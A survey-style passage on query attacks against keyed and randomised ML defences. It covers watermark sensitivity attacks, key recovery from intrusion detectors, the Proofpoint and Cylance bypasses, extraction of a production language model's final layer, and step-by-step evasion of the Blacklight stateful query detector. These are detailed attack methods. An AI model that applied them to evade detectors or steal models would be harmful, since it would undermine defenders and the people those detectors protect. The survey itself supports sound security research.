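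A transformation can also make the decision boundary jagged. Chen and colleagues prove that, on average, HopSkipJump's estimate points close to the true direction. If θ is the angle between them,

cos θ ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where d is the number of pixel values, δ is the size of the test changes, and S is the gap between the best wrong class's score and the correct class's. L limits how quickly the gradient of S can change from one image to the next. On a jagged boundary L is large, and the guarantee becomes worthless unless the attacker uses very small test changes.

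FFX encryption might make the decision boundary jagged, since it can turn neighbouring pixel values into very different ones. But this may not help much, because the network probably relies mostly on the half of the values that the method leaves unencrypted. When AprilPyone and Kiya ran PGD with a wrong key, it changed nearly every pixel value and so replaced the encrypted values with almost unrelated numbers, yet the network still classified about 98% of the images correctly. An attacker could estimate the gradient for the unencrypted values, although the encrypted ones would add noise. LINAC's small networks may also produce a jagged boundary, but Rusu and colleagues did not let their attacker query the defended model.

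Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust just because attacks on it take longer. The adversarial examples still exist if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This argument is convincing when attackers use their own computers. But queries go through the defender's system, and the defender may notice them, charge for them or refuse to answer.

The defender loses this control if the model runs on a device the attacker owns, even on a protected chip like the one Taran and colleagues suggested. Suya and colleagues' clearest example of unlimited query access is a model locked inside secure hardware on the attacker's machine.

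## Have keyed detectors failed in the same way outside image classification?

In the late 1990s, Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz pointed out that an attacker with access to a watermark detector could use its answers to remove the watermark without first knowing the secret pattern. Security researchers later used queries to recover the keys of two network intrusion detectors. They also fooled a commercial email filter and malware detector, although they had a copy of the malware detector's software and did not rely on queries alone to fool it.

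### Finding a watermark from yes-or-no answers

A digital watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher adds to a picture or recording, often to identify illegal copies. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017), in *Fraternal Twins*, describe a simple scheme in which the publisher adds random noise to the pixels and the detector measures how well an image x matches the noise pattern w. In its most basic form, the detector calculates

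w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and reports a watermark if the total is at least some threshold T. The publisher can reveal everything except w, which is the key. But the detector often has to be in public hands, for example inside a media player that refuses to play unauthorised copies.

Suppose every entry of w is either +1 or −1. The attacker, who sees only whether the detector reports a watermark, can proceed like this:

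1. Degrade a watermarked image little by little until the detector only just reports the watermark, so that the total is less than one step above T.
2. Raise one pixel by one step and query the detector. If that pixel's entry in w is +1, the total rises and the detector still reports the watermark. If the entry is −1, the total falls below T and the detector reports nothing.
3. Restore the pixel and go on to the next one.

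This is the sensitivity attack. A greyscale picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible patterns of this kind, but the attacker needs only 16,384 queries, plus a few to reach the threshold. Since a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, no attack could reliably find an arbitrary pattern with fewer than 16,384 queries.

If the entries of w can have any size, the attacker has to measure how far each pixel must move before the answer changes. Quiring and colleagues describe this method for linear classifiers in general. Take an image of four pixels whose total is 6 above the threshold, and a secret pattern of (3, −1, 2, −2):

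| Pixel | Change that brings the total down to the threshold | Inverse of the change, with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | +6 | −1/6 |
| 3 | −3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | +3 | −1/3 |

The last column is the secret pattern divided by 6. The attacker doesn't know the 6 but doesn't need it, because the proportions show which way to change the image. The shortest change that brings the total down to the threshold is (−1, ⅓, −⅔, ⅔), which has a length of 1.41. Changing only the first pixel would take a change of length 2. The attacker can also add the pattern to other pictures to forge the watermark.

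Attackers have used real detectors in this way. A 2006 post on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker mentions two cases in which researchers used a detector as an "oracle", a device that tells them whether a file contains a detectable watermark. One was an analysis of watermarks proposed by the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music-industry group, and the other concerned MediaMax, a copy-protection system for CDs. The post concludes that watermarks work best when no publicly available device contains the detector.

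Around the same time, the BOWS contest invited the public to erase a watermark from three pictures while damaging them as little as possible. Westfeld describes a specialised sensitivity attack as one of his more successful approaches. Other entrants submitted badly degraded pictures, found one in which the detector still found the watermark, and inferred which frequency components it used. Sitawarin and colleagues' guess-and-check procedure for image preprocessors also relies on finding changes that do not affect a system's output.

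### One optimisation problem in two fields

Quiring and colleagues argue that a watermark detector is a classifier with two classes, marked and unmarked. Let f be the decision function, with the secret w as its parameter, and let d(t) measure the size of a change t. An attacker who wants a classifier to give the wrong answer y* for an input x has to

minimise d(t) subject to f(x + t) = y*.

An attacker who wants to erase the watermark from a marked image x̃ has to

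minimise d(t) subject to f(x̃ + t) = "unmarked".

These are the same problem, so a method for one can be tried on the other. Quiring and colleagues draw a second parallel, between estimating a watermark and extracting a model. In both, the attacker finds points on the decision boundary and uses them to reconstruct the hidden parameters.

A keyed classifier fits the same description. If the shuffled scorer in the earlier five-query example gave only a yes-or-no answer, it would be a watermark detector whose secret pattern is the scorer's weights in a shuffled order. An attacker can use the sensitivity attack to recover the ratios between those weights without knowing the original formula.

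Watermark designers tried to defeat the attack by making the boundary more complicated. Some used fractals, and others cut small indents called "snake traps" into the boundary to catch attackers who moved along it at random. Quiring and colleagues write that these measures block some attacks, but an attacker may still succeed by approximating the boundary.

By 2006, watermark researchers also had an attack that needed neither the secret nor any knowledge of the detector's decision function. The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack estimates the slope of the detector's decision boundary from yes-or-no answers and uses it to find a nearby unmarked image, much as HopSkipJump later did for image classifiers. It is guaranteed to find the smallest change only if the boundary is convex, but Quiring and colleagues report that it has also worked against several watermarks with more complicated boundaries.

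Many recent watermark systems use neural networks to add and detect the mark, and have no key. If their owners release the detector, an attacker can run an ordinary white-box attack on it.

### Intrusion detectors with secret keys

An anomaly-based network intrusion detector looks for hostile traffic by learning what normal packets look like and raising an alarm when a packet looks too different. An attacker can respond with a mimicry attack, which makes a hostile packet resemble normal traffic in the features the detector measures.

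Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010), in *KIDS*, tried to prevent this by keeping some of those features secret. Their system splits each packet's contents into words and learns which words and transitions between words normally occur. The key is the set of byte values that separate words, so an attacker without it shouldn't know which words the detector will extract. They cited Kerckhoffs's principle when presenting the system.

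Security researchers later found that an attacker who could send packets to KIDS and observe its response could recover the key with a small number of queries. The design suggests a simple way to do this:

1. Choose two words that are common in normal traffic, such as "user" and "page".
2. Join them with the byte value to be tested, for example "user;page".
3. Submit the result. If the semicolon is a separator, KIDS finds two familiar words and gives a low anomaly score. If not, it finds one long unfamiliar word and gives a higher score.
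4. Repeat for every other byte value.

A byte has 256 possible values, so there are up to 2²⁵⁶ keys, but this procedure needs only 256 queries, a count that follows from the design and not from an experiment. If KIDS reveals only whether it raised an alarm, the attacker can first add unfamiliar material to the packet until it is just short of triggering an alarm. An unfamiliar word then triggers it, while two familiar words do not. As with the watermark, the attacker starts close to the threshold and learns one part of the secret at a time.

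Anagram, another anomaly detector, records short byte sequences of a fixed length, called n-grams, from normal traffic instead of using separators. A packet's anomaly score is the fraction of its n-grams that Anagram hasn't seen before. With sequences of three characters, "GET /a" contains four n-grams, so a single new one would give a score of 0.25. Mimicry is possible here too, because an attacker can add familiar text to lower this fraction.

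To make this harder, Anagram's designers proposed dividing each packet according to a secret random mask before scoring it. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) presents an efficient algorithm that recovers the mask from the system's responses to chosen inputs. It also reports that an attacker who knows the mask can evade Anagram more easily than if there were no mask. This may be because the attacker then knows which bytes the system will examine together, and therefore where to put the familiar text.

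Adding a secret can therefore leave a system weaker than it was without one once an attacker finds the secret, as also happened with JPEG compression in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests. Anyone using Anagram has to weigh the benefit of the mask against the chance that it leaks, and an attacker can make it leak with queries.

### An email filter that disclosed its scores

The makers of commercial detectors often keep the whole model private and have no separate key, but outsiders can still probe it. In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) give the example of an attacker who sends two spam emails that differ only in the word "Sale". If the filter blocks only the email with that word, the attacker knows to disguise it. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attackers who knew which features a classifier used but otherwise saw only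 whether it accepted or rejected each input. These attackers could evade classifiers trained on ten real datasets and models on Google's cloud prediction service.

Their attackers could submit any combination of feature values. A real spammer also needs the altered email to still deliver its message, and a virus writer needs the altered program to still run. But the change can be large enough for a person to notice, so in this respect the attacker has more freedom than with images.

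In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers attacked Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an outsider could obtain these scores by writing to an address that did not exist, if the customer's mail server returned the message with its headers.

In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) released the scored emails they had collected and the code for training a copy of the model. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case study of the attack, the copy was a neural network trained to predict an email's score from its words. Pearce and Landers then searched the copy for influential words. "Calculation" and "asset" improved the score, while "software" and "unsub" lowered it. They used these findings to write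 malicious emails that scored better on the real filter.

The attackers needed only queries, not Proofpoint's software. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official US record of the flaw, gives the same account of how the scores made it possible to copy the model.

Proofpoint disputes how much this mattered and rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. It says that the score was an intermediate value that it did not use directly to block spam, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also had a newer engine, which adjusts its scoring for each recipient. These are reasonable objections to the claim that the emails would have reached an inbox, but they don't affect the finding that outsiders could copy the scoring model. Proofpoint also advised customers to stop sending the bounce messages that exposed the scores.

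### A malware detector on the attacker's own computer

The attack on Cylance's antivirus product is weaker evidence about queries. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers installed the product and reverse-engineered it. Cylance had encrypted the model file, but the program contained the decryption key. The researchers could also run the product's scoring component on any file.

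The researchers found that the model used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on pieces of text in the file. They traced a list of exceptions inside the software to a popular video game and added text from that game to the end of malicious files. The malware still ran. One hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999, on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). The method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the analysis, attack and write-up took about a week in all.

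BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's figure as 50%, but adds that the attack would take little effort in either case. Cylance issued a patch within three days. In September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the attack still worked on the home edition and that they had been unable to check the business edition.

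Skylight's researchers knew where to look because they had the software, so their attack mainly shows the danger of giving customers an encrypted model together with its key. An attacker who could see only the scores might have found the same weakness by adding text from many harmless programs and seeing which text helped. The CERT Coordination Center did not expect an easy fix, because the remaining features almost certainly still let attackers mislead the model.

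### The last layer of a language model

Pearce and Landers trained an approximate copy, but queries can sometimes recover part of a commercial model almost exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this through the public interfaces of OpenAI and Google models.

A language model chooses its next word by giving every entry in its vocabulary a score. Its final layer calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers h:

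s = Wh,

where W is the matrix of weights in that layer. Both W and h are hidden. But every list of scores is a combination of the columns of W, and this gives the attacker a way in.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and two internal numbers, h, and its interface returns every score. Two prompts produce the scores (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). A third produces (3, 2, 5, 4), which is three times the first plus twice the second. If every further answer is also a combination of the first two, the attacker can conclude that h contains only two numbers. The first two answers also give a set of columns for W, but the attacker can't tell whether the model uses that set or an equivalent one, because replacing W with WA and h with A⁻¹h, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every score unchanged.

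The researchers recovered this entire layer, up to such symmetries, from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They found that the models' internal lists contained 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the length of the list in gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost less than $2,000. They needed no copy of the software, but the method recovered only the final layer, not the layers that compute h.

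## Does it help to use many keys or fresh randomness?

A model with a single fixed key behaves the same way every time, so an attacker can combine the answers to thousands of queries. To try to prevent this, some defenders train several models, each with its own key, and let them vote on the label. Others choose some of these models at random for each query. A defender can also keep one model and draw a new transformation for every query, so there is no lasting key to find.

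### Voting among models with different keys

If an ensemble's models and keys are fixed, its vote always gives the same image the same label, so an attacker can treat it as one classifier. Yet AprilPyone and Kiya reported that a vote among nine models withstood the query attacks that had defeated their single-key model. The published version, *Ensemble of Key-Based Models* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021), gives the same main figures of 95.56% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and attack success rates below 9% at a bound of 8/255.

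The scores that the attacker saw probably explain this result. All nine models vote on the label, but users see only the scores of one, called the front-end model. An attacker who follows those scores attacks the front-end model and hopes that the adversarial example also fools the other eight. The table shows what happened when AprilPyone and Kiya changed the front-end model's block size while keeping 2 by 2 blocks for the others.

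| Front-end blocks | Clean accuracy (%) | SPSA success (%) | NATTACK success (%) | Square Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 95.56 | 8.90 | 1.73 | 0.82 |
| 8 by 8 | 95.31 | 17.39 | 1.46 | 3.46 |
| 4 by 4 | 95.30 | 30.95 | 6.45 | 7.12 |
| 2 by 2 | 95.38 | 58.33 | 9.21 | 11.32 |

The attacks generally worked better when the front-end model was more like the others, and the number of keys mattered much less. Accuracy under SPSA was 83.69% with three models and 86.97% with nine. The defence seems to work mainly by giving the attacker misleading scores, but an attacker can ignore them and use the labels, which do come from the vote. AprilPyone and Kiya did not run a label-query attack.

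A later test by Kiya's group supports this explanation. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) built an ensemble that averages the outputs of four vision transformers, which are image classifiers that process a picture in patches. Each model had its own shuffling key. The ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.27% on clean images but fell to 1.54% under the Square Attack.

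### Choosing models at random

To counter this, Iijima and colleagues averaged three or four of the four models' outputs, chosen at random for each query. Clean accuracy stayed at 98.20%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes the Square Attack, rose to 76.29%, above the best figure they list from the RobustBench table at the time, 71.07%. With five models, accuracy under attack rose to 79.85%. On ImageNet, at a bound of 4/255, the four-model version kept 66.33%, compared with 7.37% without the random choice.

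Having several keys also limited the damage from a leak. Accuracy under a gradient attack was 98.22% with no keys leaked, 95.65% when the attacker had one of the four keys, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four.

The random choice itself adds little protection, because four models allow only five combinations: all four, or any three. Suppose the models give "cat" scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The average of all four is 0.70, and the averages of three are 0.633, 0.667, 0.733 and 0.767, which also average 0.70. An attacker who submits the same image repeatedly can therefore work out the full ensemble's score, and the Square Attack had already defeated that ensemble. If the five combinations are equally likely, it takes about 11 queries on average to see them all. An image that clearly fools the full ensemble should usually fool three of its members too, though this would need an experiment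 to confirm.

Iijima and colleagues do not report an attack that averages the model's answers to repeated queries. The figures for both ensembles come from their designers' own tests. Iijima and colleagues write that a defence is very difficult to evaluate objectively without an independent test, so they use AutoAttack as a standard benchmark. But AutoAttack was built for models that always give the same answer to the same input, and it can badly overestimate the robustness of a model whose answers vary randomly.

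### Averaging over fresh transformations

Let θ stand for everything the defender draws at random for one query, so that the classifier receives t(x; θ). An attacker who runs PGD under a single draw may find a change that works only for that draw. The attacker can respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), the gradient averaging mentioned earlier. With m draws at each step, PGD becomes

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign((1/m) Σⱼ ∇L(f(t(xᵢ; θⱼ)), y))).

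As m grows, the average approaches the expected gradient over all possible draws. The attacker needs to know only how the defender makes the draws, not which draw the defender will use next.

The method works because the average behaviour of a random classifier is not random. *Stochastic Security* (2020) writes it as

F(x) = E[f(t(x; θ))]

and points out that F is an ordinary deterministic classifier. The randomness makes F harder to measure, but F can have adversarial examples like any other classifier. Attackers in published tests typically used 10 to 30 draws, and *Stochastic Security* argues that a fair test needs enough draws to estimate F accurately.

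An attacker without the weights can average the answers to repeated queries instead. Suppose the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker wants to know the true score to within 0.01, allowing for three standard errors. The standard error after n queries is 0.1/√n, so

3 × 0.1/√n = 0.01, which gives n = 900.

A single accurate score now takes 900 queries, and halving the permitted error would quadruple that number. But the attacker doesn't need every score to be this accurate, because SPSA already averages over many random directions, and this averaging also reduces the defender's noise.

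### The Barrage of Random Transforms

The best-known attempt to make this averaging difficult is the Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT, which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019. For each query, the defender randomly picks k of n image transformations, such as swirling, zooming, JPEG compression and added noise, as well as their order and strength. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, counts n!/(n − k)! possible sequences. For five transformations out of 25, this is 6,375,600, not counting the different strengths. Raff and colleagues claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. They tested BaRT against an attack that used EOT but, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), not against any black-box attack.

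Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations in the backward pass. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that these imitations were poor, which made the gradients inaccurate. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, so the network could not imitate a crop that moved pixels much further.

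The original code was not public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Clean accuracy was 88.10%. An attack that used the imitations reduced accuracy to 52.32%, replacing them with the identity function reduced it to 36.49%, and using the exact gradients wherever they existed reduced it to 25.24%.

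They then tried to build the strongest random defence they could, using only transformations with usable gradients and searching automatically for the best settings. They also improved the attack with three changes that make it less sensitive to the noise in individual draws. It averages the network's outputs over the draws before calculating the loss, partly continues in the direction of earlier steps, and reweights the gradient inside the network. The table shows the defence's accuracy, with a bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for Imagenette.

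| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | Imagenette (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12 | 89.04 |
| Standard EOT | 33.83 | 70.79 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13 | 85.46 |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 29.91 | 6.34 |

AutoAttack was the least effective attack on both datasets, partly because its attacks usually stop altering an image as soon as the model misclassifies it once. A random model may classify the same image correctly on the next query. The 76.29% accuracy that Iijima and colleagues report under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that their random ensemble is robust.

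Opinions differ on whether BaRT is broken. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) calls it one of the few defences that still show robustness against tailored attacks, and cites 29% on CIFAR-10. But in Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison, ordinary adversarial training kept 45.30% on CIFAR-10 and 37.10% on Imagenette without any randomness.

### Why accurate random defences lose their protection

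Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether attackers had needed EOT. They attacked five random defences that others had broken with EOT, this time using one draw per step, and succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time. An ordinary attack that takes hundreds of small steps, each with a different draw, averages over the randomness even without EOT. Against a defence that rotated every image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, 50 steps with one draw each did as well as ten steps with five draws each.

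Adding more randomness causes another problem. A network that has never seen swirled or noisy pictures makes many mistakes on them, so the defender retrains it on transformed images. The aim is for the network to give the same answer whatever the draw:

F(t(x; θ)) = F(x) for every x and θ.

If training achieves this completely, the defended model gives exactly the same labels as the undefended one and has exactly the same adversarial examples.

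Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that sees a single number, x. For one class, x comes from a bell curve centred on +1, and for the other, from one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the class from the sign. The defender adds to x a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 1. The table gives the results of their formulas when this random number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move x by 0.5.

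| Classifier | Correct without attack (%) | Correct under attack (%) | Correct answers that survive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Random number added | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Threshold adjusted to suit | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

In this example, the random defences are never right more often under attack than the undefended classifier, as the second-to-last column shows. They seem to help in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, because it counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack and so leaves out the extra mistakes the defences cause before the attack starts. This apparent benefit shrinks as the defender restores accuracy.

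Real networks behaved similarly when Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette pictures. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate then rose to nearly 100%. This result does not apply to adversarial training, which teaches the network to resist the attacker's changes as well as the defender's.

### Attackers who keep trying

Random answers can also help the attacker. Suppose an adversarial image fools a random classifier only 5% of the time. If each query uses an independent draw, the probability of at least one success in 50 tries is

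1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker submits exactly the same image each time and needs only the predicted label.

Lucas and colleagues compare each random defence with a version that makes its random draw once and keeps it. If 100 images each fool the random version 5% of the time, the fixed version would misclassify about five of them however often the attacker tried, while the random version would misclassify about 92 at least once in 50 tries. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of each image. The random version was less robust than the fixed one at every number of copies they tried, including 100.

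The defender could derive the random draw from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same answer. But the attacker could then get a new draw by changing one pixel by 1/255.

Lucas and colleagues also argue that fixing the randomness does not weaken a defence against white-box attacks, but their evidence is mixed. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise. An attacker can tailor a change to a single known pattern more easily than find a change that works for all three, but a persistent attacker needs to beat only one of them.

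How much this matters depends on the application. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter may need only one success and can keep trying. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign has less control over the number of tries, and a car that classifies the sign many times a second can ignore an occasional mistake.

### Noise against label queries

Small amounts of noise do disrupt label-query attacks. In HopSkipJump's halving search, each step relies on the previous label. Close to the boundary, a little noise can flip the label, so the attacker discards the half that contains the boundary and continues searching in the wrong half. Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing hinders attackers who can make only a few queries.

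PopSkipJump adapts the HopSkipJump attack to noisy answers, and *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the strongest known black-box attack on random classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.07, on the 0-to-1 scale, increased robust accuracy against it by almost 13% but reduced clean accuracy by almost 30%. The noise had to stay below 0.02 to preserve clean accuracy, but robust accuracy above 70% required noise of 0.05.

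Zimmer and colleagues reduce this drawback by adding noise only when the classifier's confidence is low. The system first runs the image without noise, then turns on the noise if the highest class probability is below a threshold. The classifier is confident about most ordinary photographs, so they usually get no noise. But a label-query attacker has to search at a decision boundary, where the two leading classes have equal probabilities and so neither can be above one half.

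They report that this improved robust accuracy against PopSkipJump by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, while reducing clean accuracy by at most 2%. It improved robust accuracy by up to 34% against SurFree, an attack that uses the geometry of the boundary. The method suits systems that return only labels, because an attacker who can see the scores can more easily avoid the uncertain region. It does not affect an adversarial example that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, such as one made on a substitute model.

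### How often would the key have to change?

A defender can replace the key regularly instead of making each answer random. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can learn the range of transformations a random defence uses and average over it, unless that range changes over time. The defender has to replace the key before the attack finishes, so if an attack takes q queries at r queries a second, each key can last at most q/r seconds.

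Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian needed 785 queries, which takes less than 80 seconds at ten queries a second. An attacker who doesn't look for the key can use HopSkipJump, which needs roughly 5,000 queries for a typical ImageNet image, or about eight minutes at the same speed. A secret shuffle should not change the number of queries.

Replacing a shuffling key takes much longer because the defender has to retrain the network. MaungMaung and colleagues needed about 900 minutes on four A100 graphics processors to adapt a large ImageNet model to one key. To have a new model ready every 500 seconds, a defender would need to train 108 at once, on 432 processors. An attacker who spread the queries over ten accounts, each at the original speed, would cut the 500 seconds to 50.

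MaungMaung and colleagues also tried a method called LoRA, which trains about 1.6% as many weights as full retraining. It took 1,200 minutes on one processor, a third of the total processor time for full retraining. But changing the key of a LoRA model may do little good. Their guessed-key attacks give a rough idea of how well old adversarial examples would survive a change of key. Under these attacks, the fully retrained models kept about 80% accuracy, so most old examples would probably stop working. The LoRA models kept 51.56% with 4 by 4 blocks, 7.62% with 8 by 8 and 0.73% with 16 by 16.

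A defender could also train a stock of models in advance and switch between them every few minutes. But the defender would eventually reuse each key, so the attacker could save an unfinished adversarial image and continue when the same key was back in use. Training one network to work with every key would avoid the retraining, but the attacker could then choose keys at random and use EOT to average over them.

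## Can the defender stop the attack by limiting queries or answers?

A company that runs a classifier on its own server controls what customers can ask and what they learn. It can hide the scores, as AI-Guardian's designers suggested, cap the number of queries, and refuse queries that look like part of an attack. These limits are the strongest practical response to query attacks, most of which assume the service answers every query.

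### What hiding the scores changes

An attacker who sees only labels can't directly measure the effect of a tiny change to the image, but can estimate a rough score for each label by submitting noisy copies of the image and counting the labels that come back. If 30 of 50 copies are labelled "dog", the attacker has used 50 queries to estimate a score of about 0.6 for "dog", with a standard error of 0.07.

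*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) gives query counts for score-based and label-only versions of the NES attack, which estimates gradients from random changes much as SPSA does. In targeted attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 models, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 (about 13/255), the median was 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with labels. On ImageNet, the median was 10,213 with scores, and fewer than half of the label-only attacks finished within 100,000 queries.

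Other label-query attacks are far more efficient. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists average query counts for untargeted attacks on undefended models. The Square Attack, which uses scores, needed 390 queries on CIFAR-10 and 346 on ImageNet. SurFree, which uses only labels, needed 167 and 645. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that RayS, another label-query attack, needed only 328 queries to reach a median change of 8/255 on ImageNet, though that is twice the usual bound for the dataset.

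The service can't also hide the label and still serve its purpose. Even if a social network deletes banned pictures silently, the uploader can see whether a picture appeared.

### Query caps and multiple accounts

A query cap has to be high enough for ordinary customers. Debenedetti and colleagues note that in 2023 Facebook let users put 1,000 photos in an album and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. RayS's 328 queries and the 785 that Carlini used to extract AI-Guardian's mask are both below these limits.

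An attacker can get around a lower cap by opening more accounts. Carlini's 785 images form a fixed list, so 100 accounts could submit about eight each, in any order. HopSkipJump is harder to divide because each round depends on the previous one, but one account can continue where another stopped. Li, Shan and colleagues assume that attackers use multiple accounts, and cite measurements showing that online attackers commonly run many fake ones.

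### How Blacklight recognises an attack

In a query attack, the attacker submits the same picture again and again with small changes, a weakness that no cap exploits. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that stores earlier queries and looks for this repetition. It compares only queries from the same account and bans the account when too many are alike. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, later completed ordinary attacks against it on CIFAR-10, using an average of two accounts for the Square Attack and 21 for HopSkipJump.

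Blacklight instead compares each query with everyone's earlier queries, and rejects suspicious ones without banning anybody. For a CIFAR-10 image, it works like this:

1. Round every pixel value to one of a few levels, 50 steps apart, so that most very faint changes disappear.
2. Write the image out as a list of 3,072 numbers and take every run of 20 consecutive numbers. There are 3,053 of these overlapping runs.
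3. Combine each run with a secret random value, called a salt, and put it through a one-way hash function. The result is a number that looks random and does not reveal the run.
4. Sort the hashes and keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if more than 25 of the 50 hashes match those of any single earlier query.

A pixel value belongs to at most 20 runs. If an attacker changes one value enough to move it to another level, the expected number of hashes that drop out of the fingerprint is only about

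50 × 20/3,053 ≈ 0.33.

Two versions of one photograph therefore have nearly the same fingerprint, while unrelated photographs rarely share many hashes. In Li, Shan and colleagues' tests, Blacklight wrongly rejected fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, in which ECO is a score-query attack that does not estimate gradients.

| Attack | Answers used | Median queries without a defence | Queries before detection | Queries detected (%) |
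|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 1,961 | 2 | 98.4 |
| NES | Labels | 6,447 | 2 | 98.4 |
| ECO | Scores | 760 | 2 | 99.6 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 957 | 6 | 96.4 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 2,076 | 28 | 68.8 |

No attacker who kept querying after being rejected succeeded within 100,000 queries. Because the defender erases the stored fingerprints every day or so, an attacker could instead pause after each rejection until the next erasure. Even then, with daily erasure, the fastest attack would take 1,092 days to produce one adversarial example.

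Blacklight's salt is a much better secret than a hidden image transformation, because the defender can replace it at every erasure without retraining anything, and users never see the hashes it affects. Li, Shan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything except the salt and altered each query just enough to keep its fingerprint different from all earlier ones. The accumulated alterations exceeded the permitted change after 23 queries if the attacker allowed no hashes to match, and after 533 if the attacker allowed matches up to the threshold.

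### Attacks that learn what the detector tolerates

Feng and colleagues defeated Blacklight without knowing the salt. They noticed that a rejection shows the attacker that two queries were too similar. The attacker can use rejections to find out how different the queries need to be, and then run an ordinary attack with queries that far apart.

For NES, the attacker starts by submitting 20 copies of the image with a medium amount of random noise added. If the system rejects too many, the attacker tries more noise; otherwise, the attacker tries less. Each round halves the range of amounts left to search, so after ten rounds, or 200 queries, the attacker has found roughly the smallest amount that gets through. The attacker then estimates gradients with that amount, drawing new noise whenever the system rejects a query. The attacker uses the same procedure to set the size of the steps between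 one image and the next.

An attacker's queries don't have to be close to the original image, even though the finished adversarial example does. That limit therefore doesn't make similar queries unavoidable, contrary to what Li, Shan and colleagues had argued. Feng and colleagues allowed noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 in their CIFAR-10 queries, ten times the change of 0.05 permitted in the finished image.

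The next table shows their results against Blacklight, with 100 images for each attack and query counts averaged over successful attacks. The unmodified attacks never succeeded. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump.

| Adapted attack | CIFAR-10 success (%) | CIFAR-10 queries | ImageNet success (%) | ImageNet queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99 | 1,540 | 100 | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | 93 | 218 | 84 | 173 |
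| HopSkipJump | 82 | 1,615 | 50 | 27,620 |
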